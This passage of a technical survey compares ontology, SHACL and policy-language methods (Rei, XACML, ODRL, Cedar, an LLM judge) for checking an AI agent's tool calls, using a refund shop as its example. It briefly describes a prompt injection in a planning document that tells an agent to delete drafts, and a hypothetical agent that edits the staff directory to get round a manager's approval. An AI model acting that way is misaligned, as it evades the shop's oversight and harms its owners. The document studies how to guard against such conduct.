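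The action has another flaw that validation doesn't detect. Its formula for "treats only p2" is true if every patient a physician treats is p2, so it is also true of physicians who treat nobody. The action would remove any such physicians too. The hospital didn't intend this, but no constraint forbids it, so the graph would remain valid.

### Testing an action on every graph

Regression can also show whether an action preserves a set of shapes, meaning that for every graph that conforms and every choice of arguments, the graph after the action conforms too. Paying a refund unconditionally doesn't preserve R5, because the order may already have a refund. Adding the condition that the order has no refund makes the action preserve R5.

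If the data conform at the start and every action that can change them preserves the shapes, no sequence of these actions, however long, leads to a violation. The shop would have dealt with the two refunds of 150 euros, and with any more elaborate series, without examining sequences. But this guarantee covers only rules about states, and it holds only if changes made by staff and other software also preserve the shapes.

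An action fails to preserve the shapes exactly when some graph meets the original shapes but not the rewritten ones, so testing for preservation is a satisfiability problem. The action's arguments could be any names, but the test only needs to try the names that occur in the shapes and the action, plus one new name for each variable. *Managing Change in Graph Structured Data Using Description Logics* had already studied whether a property holds on every possible graph after an update. It used description logic because W3C had no standard constraint language at the time.

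Whether an action preserves a set of shapes is undecidable for full SHACL. Suppose we take any set of shapes and add the constraint that a certain node never belongs to a new class B. An action that puts this node into B makes every valid graph invalid, so it preserves the shapes only if no valid graph exists. A procedure that always recognized shape-preserving actions would therefore also decide satisfiability, which is impossible for SHACL.

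Ahmetaj and colleagues found two decidable fragments:

| What the shapes and actions leave out | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | undecidable |
| Paths of several steps, comparisons of paths, closed shapes | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| Also counting beyond "at least one", and links between whole groups of nodes | EXPTIME-complete |

R5 belongs in the middle row because "at most one" means "not at least two". An idealized machine that always guesses right could find a counterexample for rules in that row in exponential time. R3 fits the row only if the shop writes one case for each manager, and the closed version of RefundShape does not fit it. R6 fits none of the three rows because the formal language has no sums.

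Long sequences of actions can also make the constraint grow exponentially. If the members each action adds to a class depend on the class's current members, each step of regression can double the number of times the class appears in the constraint, giving about a million occurrences after 20 actions. Ahmetaj and colleagues avoid this by naming each intermediate version of the class, so the formula grows only in proportion to the number of basic actions.

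They built the test into SHACL2FOL, a research tool that translates shapes into first-order logic and can also compare two sets of shapes. Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, then looks for a proof or a counterexample. There is no comprehensive collection of shapes from real use, so they generated shapes and actions at random, favoring the kinds of constraint that are hardest to handle in theory.

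| Shapes | Actions | Growth of running time | Sequences that preserved the shapes | Prover found no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 200 | linear in the number of actions | 10% | 16% |
| 10 to 70 | 20 | exponential in the number of shapes | 33% | 8% |

The results are encouraging for a single agent, whose policy might need a few dozen shapes, but less so for a company that wants to check all its rules together. Random shapes may also be easier or harder to check than real ones. If the prover finds no proof that an action is safe, the shop should treat it as unsafe. The prototype supports only sequences that add or remove links unconditionally, so it can't yet handle the refund that the agent pays only if the order doesn't already have one.

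### Actions in description logic

Logicians combined ontologies with theories of action long before SHACL existed. *Integrating Description Logics and Action Formalisms* (Baader, Lutz and colleagues, 2005) uses class descriptions for the state of the world and for the conditions before and after an action. A companion paper (Baader, Lutz and colleagues, 2005) proposes the same kind of formalism for describing what Web services do, which is very close to describing an agent's tools.

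This research centers on two problems. Executability is whether each action in a given list can run when its turn comes. Projection is whether a statement holds after the whole list has run. For the list with two refunds on order52, an executability test shows whether the second refund's precondition still holds after the first, and projection shows whether order52 ends up with two refunds. Both problems start from a fixed list of actions, so they suit a plan that the agent has already proposed.

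*Progression of Decomposed Local-Effect Action Theories* (2017) describes regression as the central mechanism for automating both. The paper itself is about the opposite approach, progression, which updates the description of the world after each action and discards what is no longer true. Progression is easier if an action changes only a few known facts. Driving a truck doesn't meet this condition, because every box in the truck moves too, and listing all the boxes as the action's arguments would be awkward. A tool that closes a customer's account and cancels all open orders doesn't meet it either.

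Axioms make both problems harder because they force side effects. *Reasoning about actions with EL ontologies with temporal answer sets* (Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré, 2021) gives the example of an ontology in which anyone who teaches a course is a teacher. An action assigns a course to John, who isn't a teacher yet. If the action adds only the assignment, the new state violates the axiom, so the action cannot run. A causal law that makes anyone who teaches a course a teacher repairs the state by also making John a teacher.

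When John retires, a second action removes him from the teachers, but he still has his course. The axiom would be satisfied if John stopped teaching the course, but also if the course stopped being a course. Giordano and colleagues conclude that the person who describes the domain has to choose between these repairs, and that software should not choose automatically. The shop has the same choice when Ben stops being a manager and its ontology includes the axiom that only managers approve refunds. His approvals of unpaid requests should probably lapse, but deleting his approvals of paid ones would falsify the records.

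The early formalism of 2005 avoided many such cases by restricting definitions and actions. According to Giordano and colleagues, definitions couldn't be circular, and an action could change only classes that the ontology didn't define. For example, if the ontology defines a manager as anyone who leads a team, an action can't make Ben a manager directly and has to give him a team to lead. Baader, Lippmann and Liu later proved in *Using Causal Relationships to Deal with the Ramification Problem in Action Formalisms* that causal laws can handle side effects without making projection undecidable.

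### Three versions of the second refund

Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger (2025), in *Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics*, let the ontology determine the side effects. They identify three kinds, using toy blocks that each stand on at most one other block. Suppose b1 stands on b2, and an action puts it on b3:

- Adding a fact may require removing facts that conflict with it. Since b1 is now on b3, it can no longer be on b2.
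- Removing a fact may require adding facts that it implied. The data never listed b2 as a block, and the reasoner knew this only because b1 stood on it, so the update has to add it.
- Removing a general fact requires removing the more specific facts that imply it. To delete "b1 is on b2", the update also has to delete "b1 is on the block b2".

For the small ontology language they use, a program can translate all of this into the standard input format of planning software, which makes plans twice as long.

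These side effects make sense for blocks but are dangerous when the facts record payments. Suppose the shop puts R5 into such an ontology as an axiom that every order has at most one refund. Order52 has refund1, and the agent adds refund2. As with the blocks, the new fact conflicts with the old one, so the update deletes refund1. The graph remains consistent and appears to satisfy R5 even though the shop has paid both refunds.

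The planning formalism that Borgwardt and colleagues extend makes no such repairs and doesn't allow an action that makes the state inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot make the second payment, which is what the shop wants. *Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2013) takes a third approach and allows two names to refer to the same thing, as OWL does. In its example, a comic-book villain lives in city1, each character lives in only one city, and an action moves the villain to Gotham. Because the old address stays in the data, the reasoner concludes that city1 and Gotham are the same city.

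| Treatment of side effects | State after the second refund |
|---|---|
| Refuse actions that cause a contradiction, with every name standing for a different thing | the action can't run |
| Remove conflicting facts | order52 has only refund2 |
| Allow two names for one thing | refund1 and refund2 are the same refund |

A shop using such a formalism should therefore keep R5 out of the ontology and state it as a condition on the action, just as it had to keep R2 out when it used OWL with SHACL.

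### Simulating a timeline in full OWL

Most of these formalisms restrict the ontology language, but *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) allows the full logic behind OWL 2. In this formalism, actions delete and insert only explicit statements, and an ordinary OWL reasoner derives everything else. A program processes the events on a timeline in order and reports when the graph first becomes inconsistent. Sharafi and Shahbazi proved that an action's side effects are exactly what the updated data and the ontology entail, and that this kind of projection is decidable.

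Their tools can also search for a sequence of actions that ends in a chosen contradiction. Suppose the agent can also edit the staff directory. It could list Carla as Ana's line manager, have her approve the refund, and then change the entry back. Each step might be allowed by itself. If a security team describes the outcome it fears as a contradiction, the search may find such a sequence before the agent does. But the search can miss sequences, and planning with a fixed bound on length is extremely hard. Sharafi and Shahbazi place its complexity between nondeterministic double exponential and triple exponential time.

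In their experiments, five reasoners gave identical results on six small benchmarks. However, the incremental modes that could be tested, which save time by processing only the changes, answered some checks wrongly after removals. If Ben withdraws an approval, a gateway that relies on such a mode might still treat it as valid. Until these modes improve, the gateway should load the data afresh for each check.

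### Verifying every possible future

Projection follows one list of actions, but the shop wants to know that no order ever gets two refunds, whatever the agent does. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues studied such questions for systems they call knowledge and action bases, which have an ontology, some initial data, a set of actions, and rules for when each action may run. These systems can create new individuals, for example when an outside service returns a payment number. Their language can express properties such as "every superhero now in Gotham will live there forever" and "every current superhero will eventually lose their secret identity".

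Verification is undecidable even if the ontology is empty, the actions contain no negation, and any action may run at any time. This is because actions can create new individuals from old ones without limit. If each individual represents a cell on a tape, the actions can simulate any computer program. Deciding whether a particular fact ever appears would then require deciding whether the program ever stops.

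Bagheri Hariri and colleagues regain decidability with a condition called weak acyclicity. It applies to a graph with a point for each class and for each end of each property. An ordinary arrow means that some action copies values from one point to another, and a special arrow means that an action uses values at one point to create new values at another. The condition forbids any cycle that contains a special arrow. If the agent creates a refund for each request, a special arrow leads from requests to refunds, which by itself creates no cycle. But if the agent can retry on its own by creating a new request from a refused one, a special arrow leads from requests back to requests. The condition then fails, and the method no longer guarantees decidability.

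For systems that meet the condition, verification takes at most exponential time. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues think that many real business processes meet it, or would after some redesign, but they also say that the method can't be used directly on large systems because the time is exponential in the size of the initial data. The condition also means that the initial data limit how many new individuals can ever appear, so the shop's model can't contain an endless supply of new orders. The shop could verify how it handles a few typical orders, but it would need a separate argument that further orders behave the same way.

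### What a tool call really does

All of these methods start from a description of what each action changes, and none of them can determine whether that description is right. A tool's input schema lists the arguments of process_refund, but not what happens to the money, the order or the customer's account, so somebody at the shop has to work that out and write it down.

Knowledge and action bases make this gap explicit. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues assume only that an outside service has a name and arguments, and that the same arguments always produce the same result. Suppose the payment service is modeled with the order as its only argument. If the agent calls the service twice for order52, both calls return the same payment in the model, but the real service may well pay twice. A proof in the model that no order gets two payments would then be wrong about the shop. Adding the request number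 as an argument would fix this case, but whoever models the service has to know about the problem.

Timeouts are another common gap. If the payment service doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the money may or may not have left, and a model in which every call either succeeds or fails can't represent this. The gateway should record such a refund as paid until the payment system confirms that it wasn't, so that R5 blocks a second attempt. A description can also become outdated when a supplier changes its software. If an update makes process_refund also cancel the order's remaining items, the old description is still consistent and every old proof is still valid, so a reasoner won't detect the change.

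The shop can find such errors only by checking what happened. After each call, the gateway can fetch the new records from the payment system and compare them with the graph its model predicted. If they differ, the gateway should stop the agent until somebody has corrected the description. The first wrong payment will already have gone out by then, so the shop should run the same comparison on a test account before the agent handles real money.

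## Policy languages that have been built on ontologies

Even a correct description of process_refund covers only what a payment changes, not whether the agent may make it. OWL has no built-in notion of permission, prohibition or duty, so anyone who builds a policy language on an ontology must decide what to express in the logic and what to leave to other software. Several designers ran into the same difficulties that the refund policy raises, especially with exceptions and deadlines.

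### Rei: an ontology for the terms, Prolog for the decisions

Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, present Rei, a language for offices where people's phones and laptops connect to nearby printers, lamps and coffee machines. A Rei policy gives somebody a right, a prohibition, an obligation or a dispensation, which waives an obligation. Each consists of an action and some conditions. Slightly simplified, R1, R8 without its exception and R7 without its deadline look like this:

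```
has(A, right(payRefund(O), (refundAgent(A), delivered(O))))
has(A, prohibition(payRefund(O), (refundAgent(A), placedBy(O, C), flagged(C))))
has(A, obligation(notify(C), (refundAgent(A), refunded(C))))
```

Capital letters are variables, as in Prolog, the logic programming language behind Rei. The ontology supplies the terms, such as the classes of people and devices. Kagal and colleagues looked for a semantic web language that could express the conditions too, but found none with the variables they needed. In one of their examples, John lets Mark use the lab printer as long as both work on the same project. This needs a variable because two paths have to end at the same project, as in R3. In *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0*, Kagal later moved the policies into OWL Lite, a small sublanguage of OWL. According to UMBC ebiquity's project page, *Rei*, the reasoning still takes place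 in XSB, a logic programming system.

When a right and a prohibition conflict, Rei uses a meta-policy to decide between them. The meta-policy can rank one rule above another, or one whole policy above another, such as federal policy above state policy. It can also give either prohibitions or rights precedence for certain actions or people. Every request then gets exactly one answer. For R8, the shop would add a right to refund customers whom the legal department has released, and rank that right above the prohibition. A dispensation wouldn't help, because it waives only obligations.

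Rei treats obligations much more loosely. A separate monitoring service reports what people and devices have done, and the engine works out which obligations remain open. A policy can list the effects of meeting or not meeting an obligation, but the person or program under the obligation compares them and decides whether to meet it. Under R7, this would leave the decision to the model whose behavior the policy is meant to limit. Kagal and colleagues tried Rei in a security system called Vigil, which used Rei's rights, prohibitions and delegation but not its obligations.

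Rei offers more support for delegation than most later languages. Suppose Ben delegates his approvals to Carla and then leaves the company. By default, Carla's right ends when Ben's does, but a policy can let it survive if Ben was entitled to delegate at the time. Vigil makes delegated permissions expire very quickly and then rechecks the delegation chain, so a revoked right soon stops working for everyone further down the chain.

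### XACML as description logic

Kolovski, Hendler and Parsia (2007), in *Analyzing Web Access Control Policies*, started from XACML, an industry standard for access control. Each XACML rule has a target, which describes the requests the rule covers, and an effect, either permit or deny. Targets translate easily into class descriptions. For example, ∃role.Developer describes the requests that come from a developer.

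XACML has several combining algorithms for resolving conflicts between rules. A denial may override every permit, a permit may override every denial, or the first applicable rule may determine the result. Kolovski and colleagues considered these algorithms difficult, if not impossible, to express in description logic alone, because they require preferences between rules. They therefore added defeasible rules, which a conflicting rule with higher priority can override.

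To analyze a policy, they compile this layer back into a class description. Suppose the shop permits refunds in general, denies them to flagged customers with higher priority, and permits them to released customers with the highest priority. The requests it ends up permitting are then

`(RefundRequest ⊓ ¬∃customer.Flagged) ⊔ (RefundRequest ⊓ ∃customer.Released)`

where ¬ means "not" and ⊔ means "or". An OWL reasoner can now check whether any request could fit this description and also have some property that the shop wants to rule out. The open-world assumption is an advantage here, since the check should cover everything that the policy leaves possible.

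In the paper's example, managers may read and write reports, developers may only read them, and no developer should be able to write one. The reasoner Pellet found a counterexample, a person with both roles. After a new constraint made the roles exclusive, Pellet found another, a single request to both read and write, which was possible because the policy didn't limit a request to one action. A tool call that lists two orders could cause a similar problem for the refund agent.

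Kolovski and colleagues also tested the access policy of Continue, a program for managing conference papers, against twelve safety properties. Pellet took 10.6 seconds to preprocess the policy and an average of 0.42 seconds per property. Margrave, a specialized tool with a simpler logic, took 0.9 seconds to load and preprocess the policy and less than a millisecond per property. Linking the policy to a medical ontology with 3,097 classes raised Pellet's average to 1.09 seconds and added 49 seconds to classify the ontology beforehand. The tests ran on 2007 hardware, and Kolovski and colleagues intended the method for design and audit, not for deciding live requests. The translation has only two effects, permit and deny, so it cannot express a duty such as R7.

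### Exceptions in a logic that never withdraws a conclusion

R8 shows why XACML's priorities did not fit into description logic. Suppose the shop writes the rule without its exception:

`RefundRequest ⊓ ∃customer.Flagged ⊑ Blocked`

The customer behind request17 has a fraud flag, so the reasoner infers that the request is blocked. The legal department then releases the customer, and the release is added to the data. The reasoner still infers that the request is blocked, because OWL is monotonic. Adding an axiom that makes requests from released customers Allowed doesn't help, because request17 is then both Allowed and Blocked, which makes the graph inconsistent if the two classes are disjoint.

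The shop could write the exception into the axiom instead:

`RefundRequest ⊓ ∃customer.(Flagged ⊓ ¬Released) ⊑ Blocked`

The rule now fails for ordinary flagged customers. Under the open-world assumption, they may have a release that was never recorded, so the reasoner can't conclude that their requests are blocked. A gateway that refuses only blocked requests would therefore pay.

As with SHACL, the shop can avoid the exception by requiring a positive record that either the fraud team has cleared the customer or the legal department has released them. This works in OWL if the gateway refuses everything else. But if a court later freezes some refunds to released customers, somebody has to find and rewrite every axiom that grants permission after a release. Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro (2020), in *Defeasible reasoning in Description Logics*, point out that legislators usually leave the general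 norm as it is and instead add new norms that override it in special cases. *The Complexity of Circumscription in DLs* (2014) describes the same practice in access control, where policy writers start with broad authorizations and refine them with exceptions. Kolovski and Parsia, in *WS-Policy and Beyond*, also turned to a non-monotonic extension of OWL, in their case to determine whether the policies of two web services are compatible.

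The table compares the options for a customer with a fraud flag:

| How the shop writes R8 | No release on record | Release on record |
|---|---|---|
| OWL axiom without the exception | blocked | blocked |
| OWL axiom with the exception | not blocked | not blocked |
| Priorities outside the logic | blocked | allowed |
| Negation as failure | blocked | allowed |
| Defeasible description logic | blocked | allowed |

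Priorities kept outside the logic, as in Rei and XACML, are easy to read, but an OWL reasoner can't use them unless they are compiled into the logic, as Kolovski and colleagues did. Negation as failure is simple for one exception, but the court order needs another rule and another negated condition.

### Putting the priorities into the logic

Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro describe DL^N, an extension of description logic with defaults. The default C ⊑ₙ D means that normal members of C belong to D, unless something with higher priority contradicts this. R8 needs three defaults:

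```
RefundRequest   ⊑ₙ  Payable
FlaggedRefund   ⊑ₙ  ¬Payable
ReleasedRefund  ⊑ₙ  Payable
```

Ordinary axioms make every released refund a flagged refund and every flagged refund a refund request. A default about a narrower class takes priority over one about a wider class, so the reasoner goes through the defaults from the narrowest class to the widest. For normal released refunds, it first accepts that they are payable. It then discards the default for flagged refunds, which would contradict this and leave no normal released refunds at all. For normal flagged refunds, it keeps "not payable" and discards the general default for refund requests. If a court freezes some released refunds, the shop only has to add a narrower class with its own default.

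An exception should override only what it contradicts. In the paper's medical example, humans normally have their heart on the left, but people with situs inversus have it on the right. They still have a nose, but many other defeasible logics would drop every default for such an exceptional class, including the one about noses. Suppose the shop has another default that refunds go only to the card the customer paid with. DL^N keeps this default for refunds that the legal department releases, whereas a logic that drops all defaults would remove the restriction on where the money goes.

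This flaw affects most logics based on rational closure, another well-studied way to handle defaults. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (Meyer, Moodley and colleagues, 2019) shows that an ordinary reasoner can compute rational closure with no higher worst-case complexity than reasoning in the underlying logic.

Giving priority to the rule for the narrower class doesn't settle every conflict. Suppose refunds to premium customers are normally payable, refunds to customers with a fraud flag normally aren't, and a premium customer has a fraud flag. Neither class contains the other, and most defeasible logics then derive neither conclusion, without warning. In DL^N, the conflict means that a normal refund to a flagged premium customer can't exist, which an ordinary reasoner reports as an inconsistent class. The shop can run this check before the policy goes live and decide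 the case itself.

DL^N also works with existing reasoners, and reasoning stays polynomial for the logics behind OWL's EL and QL profiles. However, DL^N never assumes that an individual is normal, so a gateway has to declare request17 a normal member of the narrowest class that fits it. Optimizations have made real-time answers over large ontologies possible, but the most effective one works less well when an ontology often refers to normal members or includes data about individuals, and a refund gateway's ontology would do both.

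### ODRL: a vocabulary in OWL and a meaning outside it

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) has been a W3C recommendation since 2018, and European data-sharing projects use it to attach conditions to data. A policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and obligations, each of which applies to an action and usually to a specific party and asset, such as a file. A permission can include a duty, such as paying five euros before playing a song. A prohibition can have a remedy that makes up for a violation, and an obligation can have a consequence for not fulfilling it.

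W3C defines ODRL's terms in an OWL ontology. But in its draft on formal semantics, W3C says that neither this ontology nor the text of the specification accurately describes how a program should evaluate a policy. Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, fill this gap with database queries. They record the world as a log of events and translate the policy into a query that looks for any of three violations:

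- an event that no permission covers
- an event that a prohibition covers
- an obligation that no event fulfills

Events missing from the log count as not having happened. Inference from the ontology happens first, as a separate step. In ODRL's vocabulary, displaying is part of playing, so permission to play a video includes permission to display it. Salas and colleagues don't extend this inference to prohibitions, because the specification doesn't settle whether a ban on playing includes displaying or the other way round. A shop employee would assume that a ban on refunds also covers partial refunds, but in ODRL the shop has to prohibit partial refunds explicitly.

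An ODRL policy has a conflict setting with three values: permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, or the conflict is an error. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth (2025), in *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*, note that prohibitions become useless if permissions override them and the policy already refuses whatever it doesn't permit. None of the three values fits R8. If prohibitions override permissions, the legal department's release has no effect. If permissions override prohibitions, the general permission to pay refunds also applies to every flagged customer. If conflicts are errors, the released customer doesn't get a refund.

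The shop therefore has to put the exception into the prohibition, so that it applies if the customer has a flag and the value of "released" is not "true". Under the definitions of Salas and colleagues, however, every simple condition on a missing value is false, even "is not equal to". If nobody has recorded a release decision, the prohibition doesn't apply and the agent pays. To prevent this, the shop has to store an explicit "false" for every flagged customer.

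ODRL leaves open other questions that matter for approvals. In the formalization by Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, fulfilling a duty once permits any number of later actions. This suits website registration but not pay-per-view, and ODRL has no way to distinguish the two. If the shop made Ben's approval a duty of the general permission to pay refunds, a single approval could permit every later refund. ODRL also doesn't specify whether several people must fulfill a shared duty together or one of them can do it alone.

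Ontologies are more useful for finding conflicts in advance. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Bavarian library that grants access within Europe to its German-language manuscripts for non-commercial use. A French archive requests access within France to French-language manuscripts for scientific research. The locations are compatible because the background knowledge includes the fact that France is in Europe, but the languages conflict. The purpose is judged "unknown" because the vocabulary doesn't classify scientific research as commercial or non-commercial. If the background knowledge contains no false statements, gaps in it can lead to "unknown" but never to a false conflict. Two automatic provers agreed on all 154 test cases. The method only determines whether two constraints can hold together, so other software has to do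 the rest of the evaluation.

### A duty with a deadline

R7 requires the agent to notify the customer within 24 hours of a refund. If the shop attaches this duty to the permission in ODRL, the agent has to notify the customer before paying the refund, because ODRL treats such duties as preconditions. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth give a similar example from data protection, in which a company may collect personal data but must delete them within a month. Their formalization can't express the deletion as a duty of the permission to collect.

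The shop could write R7 as a separate obligation. In the semantics of Salas and colleagues, however, the log then violates the policy from the start, because the query checks only whether the log contains a notification, not whether there is still time to send one. A gateway that used this semantics could block the notifications the policy requires. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth define a correct access check as one that allows an action exactly when the log, with that action added, complies with the whole policy. Suppose the agent has to notify two customers. Notifying one of them leaves the other obligation open, so the log still doesn't comply, and the gateway has to refuse the message. It would have to refuse every other action too, unless one message could fulfill both obligations.

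This happens because a duty with a deadline may be neither fulfilled nor violated until the deadline. It therefore isn't a condition on a request, and a check that answers only yes or no at the moment of payment can't handle it. W3C's draft partly addresses this by giving an unperformed obligation the state "not-set" instead of treating it as violated.

In practice, R7 requires a program that keeps monitoring after the payment. When the payment goes out, the gateway can store an open duty with the customer's name and the deadline. The program closes the duty when the mail system confirms the notification, and alerts somebody if the deadline passes first. Salas and colleagues let a policy name a consequence for a missed deadline, such as an apology voucher, and a late notification together with the voucher then restores compliance. But their deadlines are fixed points in time, so the shop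 has to generate a new obligation for each refund.

Part of R7 can still become a condition on the request. The gateway could refuse to pay unless a notification is already in the mail system's queue. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth mention a related reading of ODRL's duties, in which a party only has to agree beforehand to fulfill the duty later. But a queued message may never arrive, so the monitoring is still necessary.

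The agent also needs permission to send the notification. In Rei, an obligation to send an email doesn't include the right to send it, so a conflicting prohibition can stop the agent from fulfilling the obligation. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth treat actions that fulfill an obligation as permitted by the policy that demands them. This avoids the problem, but it means that whoever can add obligations to the policy can also add permissions.

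Tools that compare ODRL policies mostly leave such duties out. Salas and colleagues have a simple method for companies negotiating over data, but it covers only permissions, prohibitions and plain obligations. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (2026) excludes duties, remedies and consequences from its analysis.

### Cedar and Google's judge model

The companies that sell platforms for AI agents have not adopted these languages for their main checks. AWS uses Cedar, and made its Cedar check for agents generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write a rule in ordinary language and the service converts it to Cedar. R8 might look like this, leaving out the part that names the refund tool:

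```
forbid ( principal, action, resource )
when { context has flagged && context.flagged == true &&
       !( context has released && context.released == true ) };
```

Prohibitions always override permissions in Cedar, so the exception has to go inside the prohibition. Unlike the OWL axiom with the exception, this version works when there is no release on record, because Cedar treats the facts it receives as complete. If the fraud flag is missing, the refund can still go through, as it does with SHACL.

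Cedar gives up a lot of expressive power to make its behavior predictable. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, explains that Cedar has no loops, that policy order doesn't affect the result, and that a policy can't open files or use the network. Every evaluation therefore ends, usually quickly, and a company can safely run policies from authors it doesn't trust. Recursive rules and unrestricted OWL give no comparable guarantee about running time.

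Unlike an ontology, Cedar has no way to derive facts from general definitions. If the staff directory lists Ben as a team lead, and team leads are managers, other software has to infer that Ben is a manager and pass the result to Cedar. The same applies to determining whether an order counts as delivered. A shop could well combine the two, using an ontology to derive the facts and Cedar to make the decision. Salas and colleagues separate inference from evaluation in much the same way.

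The conversion from ordinary language also needs checking. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example policy that permits refunds below 200. R2 requires a manager's approval only above 200 euros, so a refund of exactly 200 should need no approval, but this policy wouldn't permit it. A reader can spot such a difference in the Cedar text, and a reasoner can find it by comparing two versions.

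Google took a different approach with its semantic governance policies. Google Cloud explains that a language model judges each proposed tool call against rules in plain English, without translating them into a policy language. One sample rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the model would reject a call to refund an $89 order. The model also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for. A call must pass both checks, although a company can switch off the second.

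A judge model covers cases that an ontology can't easily handle. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a finance agent that reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it and no policy allows it. An ontology would classify the deletion as an ordinary call to a permitted tool, unless somebody had written a rule against it. A judge model can also apply a vague rule such as "unless the customer has been treated unfairly", which nobody could turn into a class description.

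The drawback is lower reliability. As Pogorelec reports, the feature was still a preview in November 2026, and Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. Google recommends first trying policies in a mode that doesn't block anything. Such a trial shows how the judge treated certain calls, but unlike a containment check, it can't prove anything about all possible calls. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, in which the model's output arrives piece by piece.

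Where the judge gets its facts is at least as serious a problem for the refund rules. The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, and Google advises companies to put any facts that a policy depends on into the instructions. That works for a fixed date but not for the day's refund total, which changes with every payment. Ben's approval might appear in the conversation only because a customer's email mentions it. Google presents the feature as an addition to other controls. In its overview, attribute-based access control handles approval limits that depend on an employee's role, as in R4.

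Both products evaluate a call when the agent proposes it. If the agent pays a refund and never tries to notify the customer, there is no call to evaluate, so a shop using either one has to build its own monitoring for R7.

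## Experiments with AI agents checked against an ontology

Neither AWS nor Google checks an agent's calls against an ontology, so evidence on how well such checks work comes from research prototypes. A checker can let a forbidden action through (a missed error) or stop an action that the policy allows (a false alarm). An experiment has to measure both, because a checker could avoid every missed error by refusing all actions, or every false alarm by allowing them all.

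### A telecom agent behind 88 shapes

Vijay and Ethiraj (2025), in *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, put SHACL checks between an agent and a simulated 5G core, the central software of a mobile network. Both work for NetoAI, a telecom AI company that publishes the agent's language model. According to its page, *TSLAM-4b*, the model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on technical documents and records of network operations. A graph with 450 nodes and 1,200 links represents the network. The policy consists of 88 SHACL shapes: 47 on which components may connect, 23 on capacity and 18 on component status.

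When an operator asks for a repair, G-SPEC extracts the part of the graph that the request concerns, and the model writes a plan of one or more actions. G-SPEC then tries out the plan on a copy of the graph:

1. It applies the first action to the copy.
2. It validates the copy against the shapes.
3. It checks that everything the action refers to exists in the copy.
4. It repeats these steps for the next action, keeping the earlier changes.

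If a check fails, G-SPEC rejects the whole plan and returns the reason. Otherwise it carries out the actions in order and updates the graph after each one. In one case, the model tried to move traffic to a base station that the operator had already taken out of service, and the third step stopped it. The same step would stop a refund for an order number that doesn't exist.

The third step comes too late, however, because an RDF node exists as soon as it appears in a triple. Applying the action to the copy can therefore create the very node whose existence G-SPEC then checks. The paper's formula avoids this problem by using the original graph. After each action, G-SPEC also updates the graph with the simulated result instead of reading the actual result from the network, so a failed command leaves a false entry in the graph.

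Vijay and Ethiraj tested G-SPEC on 500 synthetic faults, such as congestion and broken links, and compared it with GPT-4 running without these checks:

| | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4 | G-SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 82.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| Hallucinations | 14.6% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Policy violations | 8.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Time to respond | 2.1 s | 2.1 s | 2.24 s |

The checks added 142 milliseconds, which hardly matters for repairs that take many seconds, or for refunds. On synthetic networks with 100,000 nodes, they took 314 milliseconds, well below the roughly 750 milliseconds that Vijay and Ethiraj's growth formula predicts. The time grows slowly because G-SPEC examines only the nodes around a change, 48 of them in the largest network. The shop could check R1 to R4 this way, but not R6, which depends on all of the day's refunds.

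### What zero violations means

Vijay and Ethiraj count violations against the same shapes that filter the plans. A plan that violates a shape never runs, so the count is zero for any model, even if half the shapes are missing. The same applies to the perfect precision and recall they report. Testing whether the network was safe would require judging the executed plans by a separate standard, such as the number of outages they caused.

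In the paper's main example, GPT-4 is asked to fix a slow connection and restarts the component that handles connections from base stations, which would cut off the whole network at peak load. None of the shapes printed in the paper refers to restarts. One requires every component to be active or on standby, so it would catch the restart only if the simulation gives a restarting component some other status.

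The higher repair rate is also hard to attribute to the checks. A filter that only rejects plans can't repair them, so the improvement must come from the model, the part of the graph it is given, or a second attempt after a rejection, which the published algorithm doesn't include. The comparison can't separate these causes because G-SPEC and the baselines use different models. The baselines are also dated. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often a current model would propose a forbidden action.

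An ablation study, which removes one part of a system at a time, should show what each part contributes:

| Part removed | Faults repaired | Hallucinations | Violations | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 142 ms |
| Check against the network graph | 76.2% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12 ms |
| SHACL shapes | 89.3% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 18 ms |
| Telecom model | 86.8% | 8.2% | 2.1% | 138 ms |

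Vijay and Ethiraj attribute 68% of the safety gains to the network graph, 24% to the shapes and 8% to the model. These shares don't follow from the table. The increases in violations split into 64%, 19% and 17%, and the increases in hallucinations split into 48%, 6% and 47%.

The last row is odd in another way, because its first three figures are identical to those of the fine-tuned GPT-4 without checks, yet its checking time of 138 milliseconds suggests that the checks were running. If they were, there should have been no violations, whichever model wrote the plans. The graph plausibly matters more than the shapes, since a shape can only test what the graph contains, but this table is weak evidence for that.

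The paper also doesn't report how many plans G-SPEC rejected or how many of those were good, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. It divides the prevented failures into forbidden connections (68%) and missing components (32%), and ties both to the hallucination rate of 0.2%. But 0.2% of 500 scenarios is one scenario, which can't be split into 68% and 32%.

### What the printed shapes would do

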